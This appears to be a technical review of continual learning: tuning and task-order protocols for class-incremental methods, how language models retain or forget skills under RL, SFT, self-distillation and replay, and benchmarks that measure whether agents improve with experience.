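Cha and Cho applied the protocol to 15 class-incremental methods in more than 8,000 runs. In the experiment below, they tuned on 100 ImageNet classes and tested on 100 others, in ten tasks. WA rescales the output weights of new classes so that they don't drown out the old ones. The other three methods enlarge the network as tasks arrive. (DER here stands for "dynamically expandable representation" and has nothing to do with DER++.)

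| Method | Tuning classes, average over stages | New classes, average over stages | New classes, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| WA (2020) | 69.5 | 72.9 | 59.9 |
| DER (2021) | 72.9 | 77.1 | 70.2 |
| FOSTER (2022) | 72.0 | 68.4 | 61.5 |
| MEMO (2022) | 71.3 | 71.4 | 61.9 |

FOSTER and MEMO beat WA on the classes used for tuning but fell behind it on new ones. Cha and Cho conclude that the field has greatly overestimated recent methods. Their final-accuracy results support this conclusion less strongly, because FOSTER and MEMO still finished slightly ahead of WA. DER clearly leads on both measures, but it adds a whole feature network for every task.

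The first phase also shows how much poor settings can hurt an old method. With the settings in a widely used software toolbox, the 2019 method BiC finished at 39.6% and FOSTER at 60.7%. After the search, BiC reached 54.2% and FOSTER 58.4%, which reduced the gap from 21 points to 4. Researchers who tune their own method but copy existing settings for rival methods could report most of that difference as progress.

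The choice of tuning data could determine how methods based on pretrained models rank. The next table gives final accuracy on one half of ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of everyday things. EASE (2024) trains a small adapter for each task.

| Method | Settings tuned on photographs of birds | Settings tuned on the other half of ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| L2P | 70.1 | 70.4 |
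| RanPAC | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| EASE | 63.4 | 78.3 |

EASE easily beats L2P when its user can tune it on similar images, but loses to L2P otherwise. A fair description of EASE includes both results.

The usual practice is less of a problem when a paper keeps the same settings across several benchmarks, as some do, because settings that fit one sequence by luck are unlikely to fit them all. The two-phase protocol is also biased, against methods with more settings. All the methods without pretraining share seven settings, to which DER adds one and FOSTER adds six, so 30 random draws cover FOSTER's possibilities much more thinly than DER's. Arguably, though, a method that needs a long search is worse in practice. The protocol also assumes, as Cha and Cho acknowledge, that the user knows the number of tasks in advance.

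### The order and content of tasks

Class-incremental papers typically report an average over three to five random class orders. In *The Lie of the Average*, Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this practice by running all 6!/(2!)³ = 90 possible orders of six classes split into three tasks of two. Running every order is infeasible for 100 classes in ten tasks, which have about 10⁹² orders.

They also designed a protocol called EDGE, which looks for extreme orders without training anything:

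1. It passes the class names through the text half of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and measures how similar each pair of names is.
2. For a hard order, it puts similar classes in the same task and follows each task with the one least like it.
3. For an easy order, it spreads similar classes over different tasks and follows each task with the one most like it.
4. It adds one random order and reports the mean and standard deviation of the three scores.

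The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy that each approach found on six CIFAR-100 classes.

| Method | All 90 orders | Three random orders | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 71.8–92.5 | 83.8–87.3 | 72.8–92.0 |
| RanPAC | 98.5–98.8 | 98.7–98.8 | 98.7–98.8 |
| EWC | 12.5–39.0 | 26.2–27.5 | 12.5–28.2 |
| DER | 16.8–45.5 | 24.2–34.2 | 26.4–41.3 |

For L2P, the random orders missed most of a 20-point range. They also made EWC's worst case look better than DER's, when it is worse. EDGE ranked the two correctly, although it overestimated DER's worst case by almost 10 points. For a method as stable as RanPAC, either approach is adequate.

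Lai and colleagues go too far when they say that random orders give biased averages, because the average of a random sample is noisy but unbiased. They calculate that an estimate within 10 points would take about 20,000 orders, but by Hoeffding's inequality, fewer than 200 are enough for the same 95% confidence, however many orders exist. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, ten random orders give a standard error of 1.6 points. EDGE's average is harder to interpret, because two of its three orders are extreme by design. EDGE is mainly useful for finding bad cases, since ten random orders have only about a 10% chance of including one of the hardest 1%. Finding them matters for a car, which encounters things in an order nobody controls, and much less for a team that decides when to add each class.

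How classes are grouped into tasks also matters. Most benchmarks build tasks from related classes, and Li and colleagues suspected that some methods exploit this. Using five small image datasets, including digits, clothes and animals, they compared two arrangements. One treated each dataset as a task, and the other shuffled all the classes together before dividing them into tasks, so a single task might contain dogs, aeroplanes and the digit 7.

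| Method | One dataset per task, % | Shuffled classes, % |
|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | 87.1 | 58.0 |
| DualPrompt | 73.5 | 52.8 |
| iCaRL | 81.2 | 81.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 39.8 | 54.9 |
| MoE-Adapter4CL | 52.9 | 76.8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that a prompt trained on a mixed task has to be a compromise between unrelated classes. MoE-Adapter4CL, by contrast, sends different inputs to different adapters, so each kind of image can have its own adapter.

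These results seem to contradict those of Lai and colleagues, who found that grouping similar classes makes a sequence harder. A possible explanation is that whole datasets look so different that an image's style reveals its task, and shuffling removes this clue. The six classes that Lai and colleagues used all came from one dataset, so style did not provide this clue. In any case, no single arrangement is hardest for every method, and a test that uses only one may favour methods that suit it.

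### Pretraining

A pretrained model may already have learned the classes that a benchmark presents as new. ImageNet-R, for example, depicts 200 classes from ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet was trained on photographs of all of them. ADAM, a 2023 method unrelated to the optimiser, relies largely on pretraining. It adapts the pretrained model on the first task only, then freezes it and assigns each image to the class with the most similar average features. In Cha and Cho's experiments, ADAM recognised 86.8% of images of 100 bird species after ten tasks, while CODA-Prompt, which keeps training its prompts on every task, recognised 68.4%. If a continual learner can't beat a frozen model that uses class averages, its continued training has achieved little.

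Pretraining can also leave a benchmark with almost no forgetting to measure. Earlier video benchmarks for continual learning split a single video question-answering dataset by question type. *CL-VISTA* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these benchmarks on Video-LLaVA, a language model with extensive pretraining on video. Plain sequential fine-tuning with LoRA forgot almost nothing, nearly matched joint training and had positive backward transfer.

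The tasks were so alike that the model began the second with a loss well below that of a model that had not trained on the first. The original model had not already solved these tests, since joint training scored far higher. A benchmark with tasks this similar can't show which method prevents forgetting best, though anyone whose real tasks are equally similar may need no special method.

Guo and colleagues therefore assembled eight more varied tasks, from counting objects to answering questions about films, traffic and sport. They also tested the final models on five other video benchmarks. MR-LoRA and DISCO train a separate adapter for each task and choose among the adapters when a question arrives.

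| Video-LLaVA | Final accuracy, eight tasks | Backward transfer | Five other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.3 | – | 32.7 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 68.6 | −11.1 | 43.9 |
| Replay, 100 examples per task | 71.0 | −8.2 | 44.7 |
| DISCO | 77.4 | −0.9 | 37.9 |
| MR-LoRA | 79.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 |
| Joint training | 77.9 | – | 42.6 |

The two methods that forgot least did worse on the other benchmarks than a model with no protection against forgetting. DISCO also took almost three times as long as that model to answer questions. Guo and colleagues interpret the lower scores as over-specialisation, which is plausible, although about two thirds of MR-LoRA's deficit comes from one of the five benchmarks. They used a single task order, from perception to reasoning, and suggest that this progression helped sequential fine-tuning, so another order might narrow the gap.

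### Large models

At the Dagstuhl seminar, 23 researchers discussed continual learning in foundation models, the large pretrained models that people adapt to many purposes. Kanan and colleagues report that the group wants benchmarks to move beyond artificial task sequences and cover personalisation over time, interaction among several agents, models that improve themselves, and the removal of knowledge for privacy or safety. The group also wants these benchmarks to set realistic limits on computation. It calls for studies across model sizes to find out when scale alone prevents forgetting and when a system still needs a special method.

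The group also recommends finding ways to measure forgetting that take less computation, because testing everything a foundation model can do after each update takes too much. This recommendation is harder to reconcile with the stricter protocols above. Cha and Cho's protocol requires 155 complete training runs for each method and scenario, which is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a language model with billions of weights. Developers of large models could tune on smaller versions and save the full-size runs for a few task orders, but they would have to check that the best settings carry over.

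### What a paper should report

A reader needs at least the following to judge whether one method is better than another:

- **Memory.** Everything the method keeps between tasks, in megabytes, including copies of old models and importance values, with the size of the main network given separately.
- **Computation.** Total training computation, the number of passes over each task's data, and the time needed for one prediction.
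- **Tuning.** Which data the researchers used to choose the settings, and how many combinations they tried for each method, including the baselines.
- **Task order and content.** How they grouped the classes, how many orders they ran, and the worst score as well as the average. At least one order should be deliberately hard.
- **Pretraining.** What the model trained on beforehand, how far that overlaps with the test, and its score before the first task.
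- **Baselines with the same resources.** Sequential fine-tuning, random replay and GDumb where the rules allow stored data, joint training, and a frozen model with class averages if the method uses pretraining.
- **Other abilities.** Scores before and after training on benchmarks outside the task sequence.

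## How large language models take in new knowledge and skills

A language model can store what it learns in its weights, in text it reads before answering, or in a compressed form of such text. Most language models are transformers, which keep a set of internal vectors for every token they have read and use these vectors to produce the next token. Cartridges, a method from 2025, trains a small set of such vectors directly and leaves the weights frozen. The model writes questions and answers about a collection of documents, and training adjusts the vectors until the model answers roughly as it would with the documents in its context window.

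| Where the learning is kept | What an update changes | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Numbers that nearly all the model's answers depend on | Restore an old copy or train again |
| Prompt or notes | Text that the model reads before it answers | Edit the text |
| Compressed context | Trained vectors that stand in for long documents | Remove the vectors |

Weight updates are the riskiest of the three, because training on one subject can damage answers about any other.

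### Given answers and the model's own answers

Developers usually update a language model's weights by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or by reinforcement learning. In SFT, someone supplies the right answers, and training raises the probability of each token in them. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the answers itself. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model generates several answers to each question and a program scores them. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

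In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings so they could compare models that had learned the task equally well. On six older benchmarks, ranging from general knowledge to coding, the language models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, scored almost as well as before. Those trained with SFT scored a good deal lower, especially after training on mathematics.

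Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets. The best one was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows when q gives little probability to answers that are common under p. Here p is the original model and q the trained one, and the average runs over questions from the new task. The measurement therefore needs no old data.

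They tested the idea on a small network that had learned to label clothes and handwritten digits. They then trained it on digits alone, where any odd digit counted as a correct label for a 7, and measured how well it still recognised clothes. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods. The size of the weight changes explained 34%, or 58% when weighted by the Fisher information that EWC uses. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

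An invented example shows why reinforcement learning might change a model less than SFT does. Suppose any odd digit counts as a correct answer for an image of a 7, and the network assigns 50% to 7, 20% to 1, 10% to 9 and 20% to 4. Reinforcement learning can remove the 4, the only wrong answer, and scale up the rest to 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. SFT on labels that call every odd digit a 1 pushes the network towards 100% for 1. Both results are fully correct, but KL(trained ‖ original) is log(1/0.8) = 0.22 for the first and log(1/0.2) = 1.61 for the second.

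Two experiments support this account. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train a network on the correct labels closest to its original outputs, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. They also compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. The model forgot little with the two methods that trained it on its own answers, whether or not they also made use of wrong answers, and forgot more with the two that used answers from other sources.

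Their mathematical argument is weaker. They prove, for a simplified family of models, that reinforcement learning converges to the correct solution with the smallest KL(trained ‖ original). But their best predictor is the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(original ‖ trained), which is infinite for both solutions in the example above because each rules out an answer that the original network allowed. They also acknowledge they cannot yet explain why a large shift on the new task should damage old abilities, and that they did not test the largest models.

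### Reinforcement learning over a sequence of tasks

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argued that earlier tests were too easy. One test used datasets two to seven years older than the model, so the model's pre-training data may have included similar material. They built a benchmark, MRCL, from five sets of questions about images, all released in 2025, covering medical pictures, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They then trained vision-language models on the five tasks in turn.

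The table gives their results for the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that works with whole answers instead of single tokens, and CPO is their own method. The last column gives average scores on eleven tests outside the sequence, where the original model scored 59.5. Backward transfer can be calculated from the first two columns.

| % correct | Just after each task | After all five | Backward transfer | Other tests |
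|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | −28.1 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | −13.6 | 53.1 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | −17.7 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | −3.0 | 64.3 |

GRPO clearly forgot, but about half as much as SFT, so the two papers agree that it forgets less. They disagree about how much reinforcement learning forgets, probably mostly because their experiments were designed differently. Shenfeld and colleagues trained on one task and tested abilities from the model's original training. Luo and colleagues trained on five tasks and mainly tested skills the model had just acquired, which are likely to be more fragile. With GRPO, the two-billion-parameter model's navigation score fell from 54.8% to 17.1% over the next three tasks. This drop accounted for about two thirds of the model's total forgetting. Older abilities also declined, as the last column shows, so the near-perfect retention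 in *RL's Razor* does not extend to longer sequences of tasks.

The papers also differ over where to measure KL divergence. Luo and colleagues prove that the loss of reward on an old task is at most

B · √(H · D / 2),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D the average divergence per token on questions from the *old* task. A small divergence on the new task guarantees nothing unless the tasks are similar. This doesn't refute the earlier finding, which was a correlation and not a guarantee. The bound is also very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of 200 tokens, an average divergence of 0.01 already allows the whole reward to disappear.

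Many versions of GRPO add a penalty for moving away from the original model on new-task questions. On MRCL, this penalty raised the four-billion-parameter model's final accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2% but lowered the two-billion-parameter model's from 44.3% to 42.3%. Shenfeld and colleagues trained without such a penalty and attribute retention to the model learning from its own answers. Luo and colleagues, however, interpret them as crediting the penalty for part of the retention, and present the MRCL results as evidence against them.

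CPO tries to limit the divergence on old tasks without storing old data. After each task, it adds the weights that moved furthest to a protected set, and during later tasks it penalises the absolute size of any change to them. This resembles EWC but uses past movement instead of the Fisher information. Protecting randomly chosen weights barely helped (56.2% final accuracy), so the choice of weights matters. On the smallest model, CPO's backward transfer was −14.4, almost the same as GRPO's −14.5, although CPO had initially learned the tasks better.

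### Self-distillation and sparse memory

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and often a developer has only examples of good ones. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues introduced in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), lets a model learn from such examples while still training on its own answers:

1. The model receives a question without any example and writes an answer.
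2. A copy of the model receives the same question together with a worked example. For each position in the answer, it calculates the probability of every possible next token.
3. Training moves the first model's probabilities towards those of the copy.

In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a copy of the model can do the task because it has an example in its context window, and training transfers that ability to the model's weights. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues report that SDFT learned new tasks better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and forgot less, and that one model acquired several skills in turn without losing the earlier ones. The method depends on in-context learning, because there is nothing useful to transfer if the example doesn't improve the copy's answers.

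Sparse memory fine-tuning instead limits which weights can change. Jessy Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues described it in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). It requires a model with a memory layer, a large table of slots of which each token uses only a few. An update works as follows:

1. Run the new material through the model and count how often it uses each slot.
2. Score slot i by its share of those uses times log[(B + 1)/(Bᵢ + 1)], where B is a number of batches of ordinary pre-training text and Bᵢ is how many of them use the slot.
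3. Train only the slots with the highest scores and freeze everything else.

The logarithm is close to zero for a slot that ordinary text uses constantly, so the method does not update such slots. In a comparison of full fine-tuning, LoRA and sparse memory fine-tuning, the model learned a set of new facts equally well with all three, but its score on NaturalQuestions, a test of general knowledge, fell by 89%, 71% and 11% respectively. The main obstacle to using sparse memory fine-tuning is that most existing models have no memory layer.

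### What accuracy tests miss

A model can keep its knowledge and still become worse to use. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts any harmful change in behaviour as forgetting. It uses 28 existing benchmarks to measure what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions and formats. The researchers trained seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on general examples mixed with legal or medical ones.

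After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a standard knowledge test and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%. The next table shows average changes after supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture, as percentages of the original scores.

| Change, % | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant points covered in an answer | −14.1 | −18.5 | −0.9 |
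| Length and detail of answers | −35.8 | −39.3 | −3.4 |
| Following instructions | −13.5 | −2.9 | −2.1 |

Larger models did not consistently forget less. Replacing the legal examples with general ones did not reliably help either, so the specialised subject was not the main cause. Some of the changes may be welcome, since a lawyer might prefer shorter answers. Thede and colleagues accept that such changes can be trade-offs, so an average over all their measures needs careful reading.

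They also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Under matched conditions, DPO caused an average loss of 2.7%, compared with 12.7% for SFT. Applying DPO after SFT reversed much of the damage, reducing Llama's loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%. These results complicate the explanation in *RL's Razor*, because DPO normally uses answers collected in advance. But DPO also discourages large shifts from the starting model, so the results still fit the broader idea that smaller shifts cause less forgetting. The models may also have forgotten less under DPO partly because they learned less.

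Two common precautions, LoRA and averaging the new weights with the old ones, reduced forgetting but also reduced the improvement in legal work. A developer who uses either still has to decide how much forgetting to accept in exchange for new skill.

### Replay that follows forgetting

Experiments with web archives had already shown that no single proportion of old data suits every subject. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let the proportion change during training. At each step their method gathers twice as many texts as it will train on, half of them new and half old, and gives every text x the score

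(current model's loss on x) − (reference model's loss on x).

For old texts, the reference is the original model, so the score shows how much the model has forgotten. For new texts, the reference is a copy already trained on the new material, so the score shows how much is left to learn. The method trains on the half with the highest scores. The old texts all score zero at the start, and the method begins replaying them only once the model starts to forget. By the end, old texts made up between 19% and 32% of each batch.

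When a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model was trained on legal texts, it learned as much with the method as with a fixed 10% of replay, and its loss on general text rose 43% less (0.071 instead of 0.125). The advantage was less clear for Qwen models, whose original training data are not public, so the experimenters had to replay Nemotron's data instead. When a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on German texts, a fixed 32% of replay preserved performance on general tasks better than the method did, although the model learned slightly less German.

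The comparison gives each method the same number of training tokens but not the same amount of computation. Scoring two texts for every one used adds roughly two thirds to the computation in each training step, and the reference copy must be trained first. A smaller model can do some of this extra computation. When a four-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the texts for a 35-billion-parameter one, the larger model learned slightly more than with fixed replay and forgot about as much.

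*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) applied continual learning to a much larger model. The media and information company Thomson Reuters further trained all the weights of the open model Qwen3.5-397B for legal, tax and journalistic work. The final run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in computing, although all development cost about $40 million. The average legal score rose from 73.3% to 78.4%, and the average across all tests rose from 73.0% to 78.5%.

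The company says it almost completely eliminated forgetting, and its own results mostly support this. But the coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%, and robustness, one of the safety measures, fell from 66.7% to 60.3%. Averages hide such losses, and a customer who wanted the model to write software would be better off with the original. The procedure also changes Thomson's weights only while its developers are training it, not while customers are using it.

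### Eight methods on one model

Most of these studies compare ways of changing a model's weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) also tests prompts and compressed context, mainly on the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. After each stage of training, it evaluates every method on the tests from all the stages.

| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| GEPA | A prompt, which a language model rewrites after reviewing mistakes |
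| ACE | A "playbook" of notes, edited entry by entry |
| SFT | All weights, from given answers |
| SDFT | All weights, with the previous stage's model as teacher |
| GRPO | All weights, from scored answers |
| SDPO, as tested | All weights, from pairs of better and worse answers |
| Cartridges | A new set of compressed vectors at each stage |
| In-place TTT | Some weights while reading an input, reset before the next |

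The study's entry for SDPO does not match the original method. The study calls it "sequential DPO", and its appendix describes training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter et al., 2026) introduced SDPO as self-distillation policy optimisation, in which a copy of the model is given feedback on an attempt, such as an error message, and the model learns to match the copy's probabilities. The study's own review of earlier work lists SDPO under self-distillation. The study's SDPO results are therefore evidence about a form of DPO, not about the original method.

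The model learned three unrelated tasks in order, with 500 examples of each: using tools, answering financial questions, and answering biology questions. GEPA gained almost 40% on the financial questions but lost nearly all of it during the biology stage. Only SDFT finished at or above the original model's score on all three tasks. Cartridges and In-place TTT improved little, even though they could use the data from all earlier stages.

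An answer in the wrong format scored zero, so some of GEPA's measured forgetting may have been a failure to follow the format. The tests were also small. The tool-use test had only 50 questions, so a score of 55% has a standard error of 7 points.

**Changed facts.** The second experiment used four snapshots of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. At each of three stages, the experimenters gave the methods 500 facts that had changed, then tested both changed and stable facts. They call the failure to replace outdated facts "catastrophic memorizing", the opposite of catastrophic forgetting. A model with this problem would still name a country's former president as the current one after training on the new president's name.

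GEPA did best on changed facts, scoring 0.24 at the last stage, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT learned few of the changes, and its score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. According to the study, methods tied to the old model's outputs make new facts harder to learn. GRPO gained an average of 1.6 points on changed facts and kept the stable ones. Its result only partly fits this claim, because GRPO also trained under a KL constraint, which limits how much the model's outputs can change.

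The study's follow-up weakens the argument further. As in TemporalWiki, many of the edits were not real changes of fact. For a question about São Paulo's twin city, the expected answer was "Buenos Aires", although a city can have many twins. When the experimenters removed doubtful items and gave credit for partly correct answers, SDFT no longer made the model worse on stable facts. SDFT still failed to teach it the changed facts, but so did SFT, which is not tied to the old model's outputs. The cause may have been too little training, since each stage had only about 16 updates. GRPO and the tested form of SDPO both reached about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

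Catastrophic memorizing is a real possibility, but this experiment is weak evidence that particular methods cause it. GEPA's lead is also uncertain because its optimiser used validation facts to choose prompts.

**Financial filings.** In the third experiment, the model predicted whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual report. It trained on reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time. GRPO got worse, probably because chance movements in prices rewarded bad reasoning. GEPA added general advice on financial analysis to its prompt and also did worse on later years. Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58%.

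SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, the best result. However, the last score comes only from the 2020 reports, because no later year was left to test, and 2020 was an unusual year. With 50 reports, the standard error is again about 7 points, so the result is less than two standard errors above guessing.

In the last experiment, agents carried out chains of actions in web applications, where each step depended on the one before. In Gmail, for example, an agent might create a label, rename it and apply it to a message. The experimenters tested only two of the eight methods, each on a different model. With ACE's notes, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 46.5% of three-step chains, up from 32.4%. Qwen3-8B completed none without training and 40.0% after SFT on successful attempts, which for these chains came from the larger model.

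Both kinds of learning helped, but the results don't establish which is better, because SFT trained the small model to imitate a stronger one, while ACE drew its notes from the agent's own attempts. ACE also had no held-out chains, according to the appendix, so its notes may have contained advice about the chains in the test.

### Do the weights have to change?

Sutton and Javed hold that a system whose weights never change has stopped learning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* takes a more practical position and concludes that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most of the settings it examines. By contrast, Hou and colleagues count stored memory as learning, and Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues argued in their 2025 paper on GEPA that rewriting prompts can outperform reinforcement learning.

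A deployed model will encounter things its training did not cover, because prices and laws change and each company has its own procedures.

**The context window has a fixed size, so it cannot hold everything the model will need.** Even when a long text fits, the model may use it badly. In the Gmail tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with a window of a million tokens, completed only 7% of three-step chains, while DeepSeek-V3.2, with a window of 128,000, completed 30%. The study's conclusion is that using long histories is harder than storing them. But Flash-Lite is a small, inexpensive model, which could explain the gap by itself, and both models date from 2025.

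A system that keeps notes can retrieve only those relevant to the current problem, so its context window doesn't need to hold all of them at once. This works well for separate facts, such as the new name of a database table, but less well when an answer depends on thousands of small observations, none of which looks relevant alone.

**Some skills cannot be put into notes that the model can use.** Similarly, people can't learn to ride a bicycle just by reading a description of how to do it. The clearest support comes from the small Qwen model, which failed every chain of three or more steps until training changed its weights. But the experimenters never gave that model a playbook, so nobody knows how much notes would have helped. The financial experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because GEPA's general advice didn't help, but neither did training. SFT stayed near chance and GRPO got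 worse.

SDFT suggests that if a model can do a task with an example in its context, training on that example mainly removes the need to supply it again. Weight updates would then be necessary only for tasks the model cannot do no matter what text it is given.

**Skills stored in notes can also be lost.** GEPA lost its financial skill as soon as it started learning biology. If updating prompts causes as much forgetting as updating weights, prompts lose their main advantage. But the experiment required GEPA to keep rewriting a single prompt. An engineer could save the financial prompt, write another for biology and choose between them by the type of question. The old prompt would then work as before, because the model's weights had not changed. Like using a separate adapter for each task, this approach has the weakness that the system must recognise which task it faces.

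Even if all four premises were true, a company should update its model's weights only if the updates would do more good than harm. Results from SDFT and sparse memory fine-tuning suggest that careful updates can preserve most old abilities, but the legal training in CapTrack damaged the model's multilingual abilities and habits in ways that standard tests would have missed. Notes are easier to inspect and correct than weights, so they are the better first choice for facts that change often. Training makes more sense for a skill that the model will need constantly and that prompting has not produced.

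## Measuring whether an agent improves with experience

An agent's average score on independent tasks shows what it can do, but not whether it learns. Most agent benchmarks reset the agent before every task, so nothing it learned in one task can help with the next. An agent that learns quickly and one that cannot learn will get the same score if they start equally capable.

Running the tasks in a row without resets is not enough to fix this. Asawa, who leads the Continual Learning Bench project, gave the example of the AIME mathematics contest in an August 2026 talk. Its problems share no structure, so solving the first hardly helps with the second, and even an excellent learner would show no improvement. A rising score would not prove learning either, because the later problems might be easier.

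### Gain

To allow for differences in difficulty, Asawa and colleagues run each system through the same sequence of problems twice. In the stateful run, the system keeps whatever it has stored, whether as text, notes or changed weights. In the stateless run, the experimenters return it to its starting state after every problem. The gain on problem t is

gₜ = rₜ(stateful) − rₜ(stateless),

where r is the reward. A hard problem lowers both rewards, so much of its effect cancels out.

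Rewards in different tasks have different scales, so normalised gain divides the average gain by the room for improvement, as forward transfer does in Continual World:

normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless).

Education researchers use the same formula to compare how much classes of students have learned. Here are two invented systems on a task with a maximum reward of 1.

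| | Stateless | Stateful | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker system | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 |
| Stronger system | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 |

The weaker system ranks first by gain, but someone who needs the work done should choose the stronger one, because it still gets more reward after the same experience. Whether the weaker system would overtake it in a longer sequence depends on the shapes of their learning curves, which an average cannot show. Asawa and colleagues therefore report reward, gain and cost side by side.

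Normalising gives systems that start high more credit for the same raw gain. If the stronger system had reached 0.75, its normalised gain would equal the weaker one's, although its raw gain would be half as large. Normalising also penalises strong systems more for the same drop. A fall from 0.90 to 0.80 gives −1, while a fall from 0.20 to 0.10 gives only −0.125.

### How Continual Learning Bench chooses its tasks

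Continual Learning Bench (Asawa et al., June 2026) includes only tasks that meet three conditions. A system must start well below the maximum score and be unable to close the gap with general knowledge. The problems must share some hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase. Feedback from earlier problems must allow a system to work out that structure.

The benchmark has 301 problems in six tasks. Two of its authors review each proposed task, and then two or three experts in the field judge whether the task is realistic, whether knowledge from early problems helps with later ones, and whether performance should measurably improve. Each expert spent about two hours per round of review.

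| Task | Problems | What a system can learn | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio scans | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones | Overlap between reported and true channels |
| Bug fixes in two Python projects | 19 | Where the code and tests are | A working fix in few steps |
| Medical studies | 20 | How the variables in different studies correspond | Better survival estimates than the study's average |
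| Database questions | 40 | The database's layout and conventions | A right answer after few queries |
| Poker | 120 | The opponent's fixed strategy | Chips won |
| Furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates by product and city | Accurate five-year forecasts |

The condions change during most of these tasks. The poker opponent, for example, switches between three strategies and later returns to two of them.

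The first condition is hard to meet in full. Without any experience, GPT-5.4 earned half the maximum reward for fixing bugs, and a better programmer would presumably earn more without learning anything. This is one reason to look at gain as well as reward.

### The database task

In the database task, an agent answers questions about Amazon products and reviews in three groups: office products, electronics and musical instruments. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries before each answer. A correct answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong one scores 0. An agent that has already learned the database might need one query and score 0.93, while one that has to explore it first might need five and score 0.67.

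The agent starts without a description of the database, whose column names are abbreviations such as "prc" and "vrf". Electronics prices are in whole cents, while prices in the other product groups are in dollars. Electronics has no table of attributes and musical instruments has no table of categories, so a query that works for one group can fail for another. One column contains an out-of-date average rating for only 30% of office products, as a trap for agents that don't look closely.

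After question 20, the experimenters migrate the database. They add a column of updated electronics prices but keep the old one. They split the dates of musical-instrument reviews into years and months and delete 30% of the original timestamps. They also rename the instruments' attributes table, remove some of its rows and add a replacement.

An agent that keeps using the old price column gets a plausible number instead of an error message, so it can't tell from the query alone that anything has changed. According to the paper, the agent has to detect the migration, but Asawa said in the talk that the experimenters announce it. Even with a warning, the agent has to work out which parts of its knowledge still hold.

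### Systems and results

Asawa and colleagues tested five language models in six kinds of system:

- Full history keeps the whole conversation in the context window. The paper calls this in-context learning.
- Notepad has the model maintain its own notes, which it sees again at the next step.
- Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant ones at each step.
- ACE updates a playbook of lessons after each problem.
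- Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, keep one long conversation per task and compress it as it grows.

The table compares the paper's results with the public leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain, as of 25 November 2026. Rewards and gains are normalised percentages, averaged over the six tasks. A reward of zero equals GPT-5.4's performance without experience. The cost is for one run through all six tasks.

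| System and model | Reward, paper | Gain, paper | Reward, leaderboard | Gain, leaderboard | Cost, $ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 30.4 |
| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 18.4 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 | 18.5 | 24.1 | 38.6 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | 14.8 | 22.4 | 18.3 |
| Full history, Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 | 19.5 | 18.3 | 19.5 | 49.6 |
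| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| Full history, Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 | 16.4 | 9.2 | 15.5 | 7.6 |
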